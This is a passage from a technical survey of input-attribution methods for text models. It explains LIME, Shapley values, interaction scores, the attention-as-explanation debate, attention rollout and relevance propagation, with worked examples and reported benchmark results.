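Leave-one-out gives "good" a score of −0.6 − (−0.3) = −0.3 and "not" a score of −0.6 − 0.8 = −1.4. The two scores add up to −1.7, nearly three times the target.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It fits a simple linear model, called a surrogate, to the target's values around one input. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the standard software does with a text of $d$ distinct words:

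1. Pick a random number $s$ from 1 to $d$, pick $s$ words at random and delete every occurrence of them.
2. Run the model on what is left and record the target $y_i$, along with a list $z_i$ that has a 1 for each word still present and a 0 for each missing word.
3. Repeat this to get 5,000 altered copies (the default).
4. Give each copy a weight $\pi_i$ that falls as more words go missing.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts $y_i$ from $z_i$. Its coefficients are the importance scores.

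To keep the explanation short, LIME often selects a few words before the final fit. Ribeiro and colleagues do this with lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. The weight of a copy with $s$ words missing is

$$\pi_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(1 - \sqrt{1 - s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where the bandwidth $\nu$ is 0.25 by default. The fit then minimises

$$\sum_i \pi_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j \beta_j^2$$

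The last term discourages large coefficients, but has little effect with 5,000 copies of a short text.

LIME gives a weight of 0.98 to a copy of the input that is missing a tenth of its words, and 0.50 to a copy that is missing half. The texts it treats as "local" therefore include many that no longer read as sentences.

Changing the weights can change a score's sign. If all four versions of "not good" have equal weight, the best linear fit gives "good" a score of 0.25 and "not" a score of −0.85. If the empty text has zero weight, a linear model can match the other three versions exactly, and its coefficients are the leave-one-out scores, −0.3 for "good" and −1.4 for "not". Mardaoui and Garreau saw a sign change in a real document, where the word "came" had a negative score at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

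LIME can still find real problems. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Anyone can confirm this shortcut without relying on LIME by counting words in the training data.

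Some theory also supports LIME. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that, with enough samples, LIME gives large coefficients to the words that decide the output of a simple decision tree. For a linear model, each coefficient is approximately the model's weight for the word times the word's value in the input. These results are useful checks, but they cover models that are already easy to interpret.

### How much LIME changes between runs

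Because LIME deletes words at random, two runs on the same text can give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on each of several newsgroup posts. For one post, it chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time. For others, the selected words varied or had no clear connection to the topic. The researchers took the uninformative words as a sign that the model was less credible on those posts. They did not compare the words with the classifier's own weights to check whether LIME was describing it correctly.

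Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, varied the number of samples from 1,000 to 7,000 for classifiers based on BERT and two related models, and compared each explanation with the one from the default 5,000. Average similarity was 71.5% for film reviews, and 82% and 84% for two collections of shorter texts. Explanations changed most when there were few samples. According to *S-LIME* (2021), lasso makes the instability worse because it can select irrelevant words.

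Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the scores converge as the number of samples grows, but the number needed to guarantee this is proportional to $d^9 e^{10/\nu^2}$, where $d$ is the number of distinct words and $\nu$ is the bandwidth. For 50 distinct words and the default bandwidth, that is more than $10^{80}$. Far fewer are enough in practice, so rerunning LIME with new random deletions is a better check than the theorem. Agreement between runs shows only that there were enough samples, because a different bandwidth could still give different scores.

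### Shapley values

Shapley values come from a 1953 method by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Applied to text, the method adds the words one at a time, records how much each one changes the target, and averages over every possible order. "Not good" has only two orders:

| Order | Change from "good" | Change from "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "good", then "not" | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 | −0.6 − 0.8 = −1.4 |
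| "not", then "good" | −0.6 − (−0.3) = −0.3 | −0.3 − 0 = −0.3 |
| Average | 0.25 | −0.85 |

The averages add up to −0.6, as completeness requires. "Good" has a negative leave-one-out score because that method tests it only alongside "not", where it lowers the target by 0.3. Its Shapley value is positive because the average also includes the order in which "good" is added first, where it raises the target by 0.8.

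Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. Deleting "good" would raise the target from −0.6 to −0.3, whereas someone who read 0.25 as a forecast would expect it to fall.

For a set $N$ of $n$ words, the Shapley value of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here the value function $v(S)$ is the target when only the words in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$.

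This averaging also splits credit between redundant words. In the review of the awful soup and dreadful bread, whichever complaint is added first raises the target from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.5.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) named this approach SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores satisfy completeness, an absent word scores zero, and a word's score does not fall if a change to the model leaves that word's contribution to every partial input the same or larger.

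The theorem assumes that $v(S)$ is a fixed number. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that some of the properties can fail when a language model samples its answers randomly. For example, a word the model ignores could get a nonzero score just because two runs produced different answers. Using the log-probability of a fixed answer as the target avoids this.

### What the model receives when words are absent

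The theorem also leaves open how to calculate $v(S)$, which requires a removal operator. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019), the authors show that different choices give very different scores, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". They compare three value functions, where $x_S$ stands for the words that remain and $x'_{\bar S}$ for whatever fills the gaps:

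| Gaps filled with | Value function |
|---|---|
| A fixed reference, such as a mask | $F(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$ |
| Random substitutes | The average of $F(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$ over substitutes drawn without regard to $x_S$ |
| Substitutes that fit the remaining words | The average of $F$ over texts that contain $x_S$ |

Suppose a classifier returns 1 if a text contains "Francisco" and 0 otherwise, and the input is "San Francisco". If a mask replaces each hidden word, "San" alone gives 0, so "Francisco" scores 1 and "San" scores 0. Random substitutes give almost the same scores. Now suppose the substitutes fit the context and, for simplicity, "San" and "Francisco" always occur together. When only one word is hidden, its substitute is always the original word, so the classifier returns 1. If the average output is close to 0 when both words are hidden, each word scores about 0.5, even though the classifier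 never uses "San".

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a model of diabetes progression. The model ignored seven of its ten inputs, but the value function that accounts for context assigned nonzero scores to them. An auditor could wrongly conclude that a model used a forbidden input. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend a fixed reference.

*shapr* (2025) argues that random substitutes create implausible combinations, for which a model's output has little practical relevance. *InstaSHAP* (2025) objects that fixed and random substitutes emphasize the model's formula too much and the patterns in the data too little. But the formula is what matters to someone who wants to know what the model uses, so a fixed reference suits that question better, provided that the model handles the gaps sensibly. Substitutes that fit the context are better for finding out which words carry information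 about the output.

Two studies that report "SHAP values" may have used different value functions. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with substitutes that fit the context, but their practical methods treat the inputs as independent, which amounts to using random substitutes. Sarpong and Commey note that the two kinds of substitute give the same values only when the inputs are independent, and words in a sentence almost never are.

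*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) gives an example of how much the choice of substitute words matters. A BERT classifier labelled the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. In one sample, "brief" replaced "confusing", and the probability of the negative label was 0.03 with "plot" and 0.51 with "practice" in its place, so "plot" seemed to count strongly against the label. When "vague" replaced "confusing", the probability was 0.71 with "plot" and 0.82 with "script", a much smaller difference.

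Lu's reference ranking places "plot" second among the words that support the negative label, but Shapley values often ranked it incorrectly, whether the substitutes were random or context-based. Lu chose the reference ranking by testing candidates that other researchers had proposed, so it is not an independent ground truth. The example is better evidence that a score based on a few substitutes can be misleading.

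*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, blocks attention to the absent tokens instead of replacing them. It argues that replacements such as black pixels still carry information. Blocking attention removes that information, but a model may not have learned to handle missing tokens either.

### Reducing the number of runs

A text of $n$ words has $2^n$ partial versions, about a million for 20 words and $10^{30}$ for 100, so exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for most texts. The simplest estimate averages over a random sample of orders of adding the words. Each order takes about $n$ runs of the model, and the scores vary from sample to sample.

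KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses a linear surrogate like LIME's, but chooses the weights so that the coefficients are Shapley values. A partial text with $k$ of the $n$ words has the weight

$$\pi(k) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

This is infinite for the empty and the full text, so the surrogate has to match both exactly. For a text of ten words, the two methods weight a partial text very differently:

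| Words kept | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.0014 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

LIME gives little weight to a nearly empty text, while KernelSHAP gives it as much as a nearly complete one. For "not good", the surrogate must give 0 for the empty text and −0.6 for the full phrase. If "good" scores $a$, "not" must score $-0.6 - a$. The texts with one word have equal weights, so KernelSHAP minimises

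$$(0.8 - a)^2 + (-0.3 + 0.6 + a)^2$$

The minimum is at $a = 0.25$, which gives the Shapley values of 0.25 and −0.85. For longer texts, KernelSHAP fits the surrogate to a sample of partial texts, so its scores are also estimates. In tests on two decision trees, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that regression estimated Shapley values much more accurately than averaging over sampled orders did.

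Partition SHAP reduces the number of model runs by grouping words into phrases, and phrases into larger units. It computes Owen values, a version of Shapley values in which the members of a group must be added consecutively, with no words from other groups in between. A text of sixteen words has 65,536 partial versions. If the words form four phrases of four words each, computing Owen values requires only the 464 versions in which at most one phrase is partly present. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) extends the calculation to several levels of groups. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) uses a grammatical parser to group the words in a text.

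The groups also affect the scores, even when the model and text stay the same. Suppose a review calls the soup "awful and greasy" and the bread "dreadful", and any one of these three words is enough to raise the target from 0 to 1. The Shapley value of each word is 1/3. If "awful" and "greasy" are grouped together and "dreadful" is separate, each group is added first in half of the orderings, so "dreadful" scores 1/2 and the other two score 1/4 each. A study that uses Partition SHAP should therefore report how it grouped the words.

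### What one number per word leaves out

The score of 0.25 for "good" is the average of the word's effects in the two orders, 0.8 and −0.3. A model that simply added 0.25 for "good" and −0.85 for "not" would have the same Shapley values for "not good", but it would rate "good" alone at 0.25 instead of 0.8. The Shapley values therefore can't show whether a model adds a fixed amount for each word or lets one word change the effect of the other.

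An interaction score measures the difference between the effect of two words together and the sum of their separate effects:

$$I = v(\text{not good}) - v(\text{good}) - v(\text{not}) + v(\varnothing) = -0.6 - 0.8 + 0.3 + 0 = -1.1$$

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, show that a word's Shapley value is its effect on its own plus half of each of its pair interactions. (Their scores for pair interactions also include a share of any interactions among larger groups.) "Good" therefore scores 0.8 − 0.55 = 0.25, and "not" scores −0.3 − 0.55 = −0.85. Leave-one-out gives each word the whole interaction, so its scores add up to −1.7.

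Scoring interactions separately from single words can prevent a serious misreading. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example. Masking "never" makes the model's output negative. Methods that score single words mark both "never" and "fails" as positive, so a reader might think the model treats "fails" as praise. An interaction score for the pair shows that the positive effect depends on both words.

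Words scored as a pair need not be next to each other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives an example from fact-checking, where "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence. Scores for single words can mark both occurrences as important without showing that the model matched them, but a score for the pair can show this. The thesis also describes scores for interactions between longer spans of text.

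A span's total effect differs from the interaction between its words. "Not good" as a unit changes the target by −0.6, while the interaction between "not" and "good" is −1.1. The total effect helps predict what happens if someone deletes the phrase, and the interaction helps show whether the model combines the words.

Interactions can also have a direction. Baniecki and colleagues measure how much the presence of one word changes another word's score. The effect is the same both ways for Shapley values, but not for some other methods. When they used relevance propagation on a medical prompt for the language model Gemma 3, "embolism" increased the score of "pulmonary", while "pulmonary" reduced the score of "embolism". The researchers describe their language-model results as a qualitative look at a few prompts.

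### Finding interactions in long texts

A long text has too many pairs of words to test each one, and even more groups of three or four. According to Kang and colleagues, earlier methods that scored every combination could handle only about 20 inputs. Their method, SPEX, handles about 1,000 because it assumes that only a few interactions have a large effect. It uses error-correcting codes to choose which words to mask, so it can identify those interactions without testing every combination.

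SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this by a factor of about ten with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a group of words interacts strongly, smaller groups within it usually do too. ProxySPEX fits decision trees, which are good at learning such patterns, to the model's outputs for masked texts, then extracts the interactions from the trees. It predicted the model's outputs for new masks 15–25% better than a linear surrogate with one coefficient per word.

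This is good evidence that single-word scores miss some of the model's behaviour. However, both studies tested their methods on random masks, which hide about half of the input on average. Interactions that help to predict outputs for masked texts may matter less when the text is complete.

Butler and colleagues also cite results in which SHAP scores predicted the outputs for masked inputs worse than a constant guess, likely because KernelSHAP gives little weight to texts with about half their words missing. Its scores can divide the total exactly as the Shapley formula requires and still poorly predict the model's output on those texts.

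Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) improved on ProxySPEX with ProxySHAP, which they describe in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. ProxySHAP calculates the trees' interactions exactly and can add a correction for the difference between the trees and the original model. Across 54 datasets, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX and an extension of KernelSHAP. But the correction can make the estimates less accurate when there are many inputs or the interactions involve more than two of them. The researchers recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs.

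The main tests compared ProxySHAP's estimates with exact interaction scores for the same value function. A low error therefore shows that the estimates are accurate, but not that the value function was a sensible choice. If a mask distorts the model's output, ProxySHAP will accurately measure interactions that the mask created.

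## Attention weights and relevance passed back through the layers

LIME and Shapley values can need thousands of runs to explain one prediction. Attention weights need no extra runs, because the model calculates them anyway. In the text classifiers that started the dispute over these weights, a bidirectional LSTM turns each word $t$ into a hidden vector $h_t$. An attention layer rates each vector with a number, applies softmax to turn the ratings into weights $\alpha_t$ and averages the vectors:

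$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

The rest of the classifier receives only this average. Since the weights are never negative and sum to 1, a weight of 0.6 on "awful" can look like 60% of the reason for a negative label. Early translation models encouraged this reading because their weights often linked words to their translations.

### The dispute over attention weights

If attention weights show importance, they should agree with other importance scores, and very different weights should lead to different predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested both consequences in *Attention is not Explanation*.

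Jain and Wallace found that an LSTM's attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a type of rank correlation. On film-review sentences, the average τ was 0.38–0.40 with gradients and 0.33–0.34 with leave-one-out. On posts about hockey and baseball, all the averages were between 0.05 and 0.14. When they replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to 0.65–0.69 on both datasets. The likely reason is that an LSTM's vector for one word also contains information about the others, so the weight on that vector doesn't apply to that word alone.

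They then looked for alternative weights, as different as possible from the originals, that changed a classifier's output by at most 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. Alternative weights were easy to find for many texts. The main exception was hospital notes from patients with diabetes, probably because a few words in them indicate the diagnosis.

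Suppose an LSTM has spread the negative sentiment in "The soup was awful" so evenly that each of the four hidden vectors provides 2 units of evidence for the negative label. The attention-weighted average is then 2 whatever the weights are. The model may still depend entirely on "awful", since deleting that word could change all four vectors.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether attention weights identify the hidden vectors that matter, regardless of which words those vectors represent. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and ran the final layer again. Zeroing the highest weight usually changed the output more than zeroing a random one. But in models whose last attention layer weighted whole sentences, the decision for 84–90% of documents stayed the same in both cases.

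They also erased attention weights one after another until the decision changed. Ordering the weights by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight often took fewer erasures than starting with the largest. In every model that mixed information between words, the number of documents on which the gradient order needed fewer erasures was at least 1.6 times the number on which the attention order did. The gradient has an advantage in this test because it estimates the effect of changing a weight, but the result still shows that a decision often doesn't depend on the largest weights. In models without mixing, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

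Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched separately for each text and put the resulting weights into a trained model, although no model had learned to produce them. A full film review averages 179 words and the classifier returns one number, so many sets of weights will give the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

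"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed fairer tests of whether attention explains a model's predictions. Training models with equal weights for every word lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. The later tests excluded the news data, because attention can't explain much in a model that doesn't need it. Retraining the original model with eight random seeds was enough to change the weights considerably for hospital notes without diabetes, so finding different weights there is less surprising.

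Next, they trained a whole model to copy the original's predictions while using different attention weights. This adversary succeeded, but its weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had for a similar change in output. On full film reviews, one adversary had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, and its weights diverged from the original's by 0.405 out of a maximum of 0.69.

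Finally, they gave fixed weights to a simple model that processes each word without context. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this model.

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
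| Taken from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped the simple model on all four datasets, while the adversary's were worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. The weights from normal training are therefore far from arbitrary. But this doesn't show that the LSTM relied on the highlighted words, since a person's list of sentiment words might help the simple model too. The adversary matters more to an auditor because it shows that two models can make nearly the same predictions with very different weights. A high weight is a reason to test a word, but it is weak evidence that the prediction depended on that word.

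In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) questioned why anyone would use attention to find out which input words mattered. A developer can instead use gradients, relevance propagation or erasure, which cover the whole calculation from input to output, whereas attention weights describe one step in the middle. Using attention weights also saves hardly any computation compared with a gradient.

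Bastings and Filippova also warn against generalising from text classifiers. Forcing equal attention weights on a translation model does serious damage, so attention matters more there than in classifiers. But they cite a study in which gradient-based scores matched words to their translations better than attention did. Their case rests mainly on what each method is designed to measure, which doesn't guarantee that gradients measure it well. In a 2026 test on Llama-3.1-8B, described below, raw attention did better than plain gradients.

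### Why raw weights mislead in transformers

A transformer has far more weights to choose from. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces about five million weights. In each head, position $i$ receives

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the vector that the head makes from position $j$. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5. The position with the smaller weight contributes more.

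In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found that BERT gives high weights to the token that separates two passages, but the vectors from that token tend to be short. The correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for this token and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their weights were not noticeably lower. The researchers suggest using the length of the weighted vector $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$ instead of the weight alone. This length is a better measure of how much a head transfers from a token, but a long vector can still point in a direction that has no effect on the target.

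The first token plays a similar role in language models that write text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt for Llama 405B went to the marker at the start of the text. They think this lets an attention head have almost no effect when none is needed. One head in Gemma 7B responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker, which has the shortest vector in that head. Removing the marker also made the effects of a small edit, such as changing "greatest" to "best", spread much further through the model. However, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis suggesting that the first token carries global information that affects the output.

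Attention weights also leave out the residual connection, which adds a position's previous vector to the output of attention. The weights in a later layer don't reflect how earlier layers have mixed information from different words.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to correct for mixing and residual connections using only the weights. Their method, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer into one matrix $W$, adds the residual connection as an equal partner and multiplies the layers together:

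$$A^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,W^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde{A}^{(\ell)} = A^{(\ell)}\tilde{A}^{(\ell-1)}$$

Take a two-layer model that reads "awful soup" and makes its prediction at "soup". In the first layer, "soup" gives a weight of 0.8 to "awful" and 0.2 to itself, while "awful" attends only to itself. In the second layer, "soup" gives 0.1 to "awful" and 0.9 to itself. The last layer alone suggests that "awful" hardly matters. With the residual connection, the first-layer weights for "soup" become 0.4 and 0.6, and the second-layer weights become 0.05 and 0.95. The rollout score for "awful" is then

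$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.4 = 0.43$$

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They compared the scores with the effect of replacing each word with an unknown-word token. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, where they compared the scores with gradients, the correlation rose only from 0.09 to 0.13.

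Rollout still leaves out the lengths of the vectors and the calculations in the feed-forward blocks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of movement through the attention weights, not of the hidden vectors. *AtMan* (2023) points out that rollout also ignores the output distribution, so a word gets the same score whether the label being explained is "negative" or "positive". Abnar and Zuidema warn of another bias in models that write text, where early tokens accumulate high scores because later positions can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse.

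### How relevance propagation works

Relevance propagation starts at the target and works backwards, dividing it among the units of each layer in turn. Bach and colleagues introduced the method in 2015. Its conservation rule, which *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) describes as typical of the method, keeps the total the same from layer to layer:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(\ell)} = \sum_j R_j^{(\ell+1)}$$

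In a linear layer, unit $j$ has the value $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij}$. It passes its relevance $R_j$ down in proportion to what each input contributed to that value:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

For example, suppose the inputs are $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, the hidden units are $h_1 = x_1 + 2x_2$ and $h_2 = 2x_1 - 2x_2$, and the target is $F = h_1 + 3h_2$. The hidden values are 4 and 2, so the target is 10, of which $h_1$ contributes 4 and $h_2$ contributes 6.

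| Hidden unit | Value | Relevance | Passed to $x_1$ | Passed to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| $h_2$ | 4 − 2 = 2 | 6 | 12 | −6 |
| Total | | 10 | 14 | −4 |

The scores of 14 and −4 add up to the target. Gradient times input gives the same scores here, and Sarpong and Commey list this as a known equivalence for ReLU networks without bias terms.

The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 1.01 and −1 to a unit, the unit's value is 0.01 and the inputs receive 101 and −100 times its relevance. A common fix, the ε-rule, adds a small number to the denominator. Adding 0.09 reduces the multiples to 10.1 and −10, but the inputs then receive only a tenth of the unit's relevance in total, so relevance is no longer fully conserved.

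DeepLIFT, a related method by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, compares each unit with its value on a baseline input. For the saturated function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, the output rises by 1 between the baseline $x = 0$ and the input $x = 2$. DeepLIFT therefore uses the average slope, 1/2, and gives the input a score of $2 \times 1/2 = 1$, whereas the ordinary gradient would give 0. In a deeper network, DeepLIFT multiplies the average slopes of separate units, while integrated gradients averages the product of the slopes along a path. The results can differ, although Sarpong and Commey note that they converge for small changes in the input.

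### Extra rules for attention and normalisation

The linear rule assumes fixed weights, but a transformer calculates its attention weights from the text. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and layer normalisation as the places where gradient times input fails to conserve relevance. It therefore treats the attention weights, and the number that normalisation divides by, as constants. All of a head's relevance then goes to the vectors it copies, and none to the words that determined the attention weights. If "soup" in a question makes a head attend to "awful" in a review, "awful" receives all the relevance from that head.

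AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, also sends relevance through the attention weights. It divides the relevance of a product equally between the two factors, so the weights get half and the copied vectors get half. For the softmax that turns ratings $x_i$ into weights $s_i$, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the rule from gradient times input:

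$$R_{x_i} = x_i\Big(R_{s_i} - s_i \sum_j R_{s_j}\Big)$$

This step doesn't conserve relevance. If the ratings are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. When those weights have relevance 1 and 0, the ratings receive relevance 0.24 and 0. Adding 1 to both ratings leaves the weights unchanged, but the ratings' relevance becomes 0.36 and −0.12. The model behaves identically in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the rule.

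*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) found a similar problem in AttnLRP's rule for products, which can give different scores to two ways of writing the same function. On film-review sentences, AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out was 0.22. Treating the attention weights as constants raised it to 0.52, with most of the gain in the middle and later layers. Leave-one-out also misses some effects, so the low correlation shows that the two methods disagree more than it shows that AttnLRP is wrong.

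The choice of rule matters less in some other models. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* applied relevance propagation to transformers that process gene activity. In the STATE model, AttnLRP and the constant-weight rule ranked genes almost identically, with correlations of 0.946 and 0.999 in two comparisons. Relevance propagation was more faithful than rollout and the other methods on every architecture in the study, as measured by masking the top-ranked genes.

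These rules add little computation to an explanation. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements a method closely related to AttnLRP as gradient times input with a few altered derivatives, so it takes one backward pass.

### Decomposition and layer-wise target propagation

Decomposition methods write each hidden vector as a sum of parts, one for each input word, and follow the parts forward through the network. This works only if the network is linear, so they hold the attention weights and other nonlinear steps fixed. For instance, if an activation function turns 2 into 1.8, one option is to treat it as multiplication by 0.9. Parts of 3 and −1 then become 2.7 and −0.9, which still add up to 1.8. The amount of computation grows with the number of parts. DePass, a decomposition method from 2025, processes them in batches, with one forward pass per batch.

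Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, avoid this cost by working backwards. If the fixed network is a matrix $M$ and the vector $t$ picks out the target's logit, then

$$t \cdot (Mx) = (M^\top t) \cdot x$$

LTP calculates $M^\top t$ in one backward pass and scores each word by the dot product of its vector with the matching part of the result. It sends half of each attention head's share through the copied vectors and a quarter each through the queries and keys, which together determine the attention weights.

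The researchers tested six models with between about 0.8 and 32 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GPT-2 families. The tasks were completing facts, answering questions about a paragraph and judging film reviews, though not every model did all three. They replaced the top-ranked tokens with zero vectors and tracked the probability of the correct next token, then did the reverse and kept only the top-ranked tokens. The total score is the area under the second curve minus the area under the first, so higher is better. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

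| Method | Facts | Questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention, average | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
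| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

LTP did best on all three tasks here, but not with every model. Average attention beat it on film reviews with Llama-2-7B (31.85 to 26.32), and DePass beat it on facts with Qwen3-4B (20.50 to 15.83). The comparison also leaves out AttnLRP, even though LTP uses AttnLRP's softmax rule and, by default, divides products in the same proportions. The results therefore support this family of rules but can't show that LTP improves on AttnLRP.

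Raw attention did surprisingly well, and rollout did worse than a random order on facts. Raw attention may have done well partly because the test on facts excluded special tokens and the other two tests removed only words from the paragraph or review. High weights on the start marker therefore couldn't lower its score. Answering a question from a paragraph also often means copying a few words, and attention may show where the model copied them from.

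In a further experiment on film reviews, LTP scored 38.3 with its default division of relevance, 28.4 when all of attention's share went through the copied vectors, and 6.8 when all of it went through queries and keys. This suggests that attention weights should receive some relevance, which conflicts with the finding that holding them constant improves agreement with leave-one-out. However, the two studies used different measures, and leave-one-out assigns little importance to repeated opinions, which are common in longer reviews. The best division may also depend on the purpose, since LTP located important attention heads and neurons better when queries, keys and gates received more than their default share.

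LTP took 129 seconds on the question-answering data with Llama-3.1-8B, while DePass took 5,452. Jantsch and colleagues didn't time gradient methods, but LTP needs the same number of passes as a plain gradient and far fewer than integrated gradients. It also needs memory for the stored activations.

LTP's scores do not satisfy completeness, which would require them to add up to the target logit. The normalised gap between their sum and the logit was 0.73, where 0 would be exact, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input. A score of 2 therefore doesn't mean that a word added 2 to the logit. LTP also explains only the logit of the chosen token, so it doesn't show how a word affects the logits of other tokens.

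## Scoring the input of a model that writes text

A review classifier returns one label, but a chatbot's answer may contain hundreds of tokens, and the model calculates a probability for each. A researcher therefore has to choose which part of the answer to explain before scoring the words of a prompt.

### Targets for generated text

The simplest target is the logit or log-probability of one token. For a longer passage, researchers usually keep the model's original response fixed and measure how likely the model would be to write it from an altered prompt. If the prompt is $P$ and the response $R$ consists of tokens $r_1, \dots, r_m$, the target is a sum:

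$$\log p(R \mid P) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(r_i \mid P, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

To explain one sentence of the response, they add up only the terms for its tokens. Each term also depends on the earlier part of the response, which can hide the influence of the prompt. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If the prompt contains the year of birth, removing it makes the first sentence less likely. But it may hardly affect the second, because the model can work out the age from the sentence it has just written.

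*Tokengeist* (2026) deals with this by tracing a statement to earlier text in a conversation, and then that text to its own sources. With the model Qwen2.5-7B and the scoring method ContextCite, described below, this raised the share of correct sources found from 41.6% to 85.7%.

### Explaining one word against another

A single token can reflect several decisions. When GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", the predicted word is an "-ing" form, something dogs do, and something people want to stop. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, found that ordinary scores often rank the word just before the prediction highest, in this case "from". That word helps to explain the "-ing", but not why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying".

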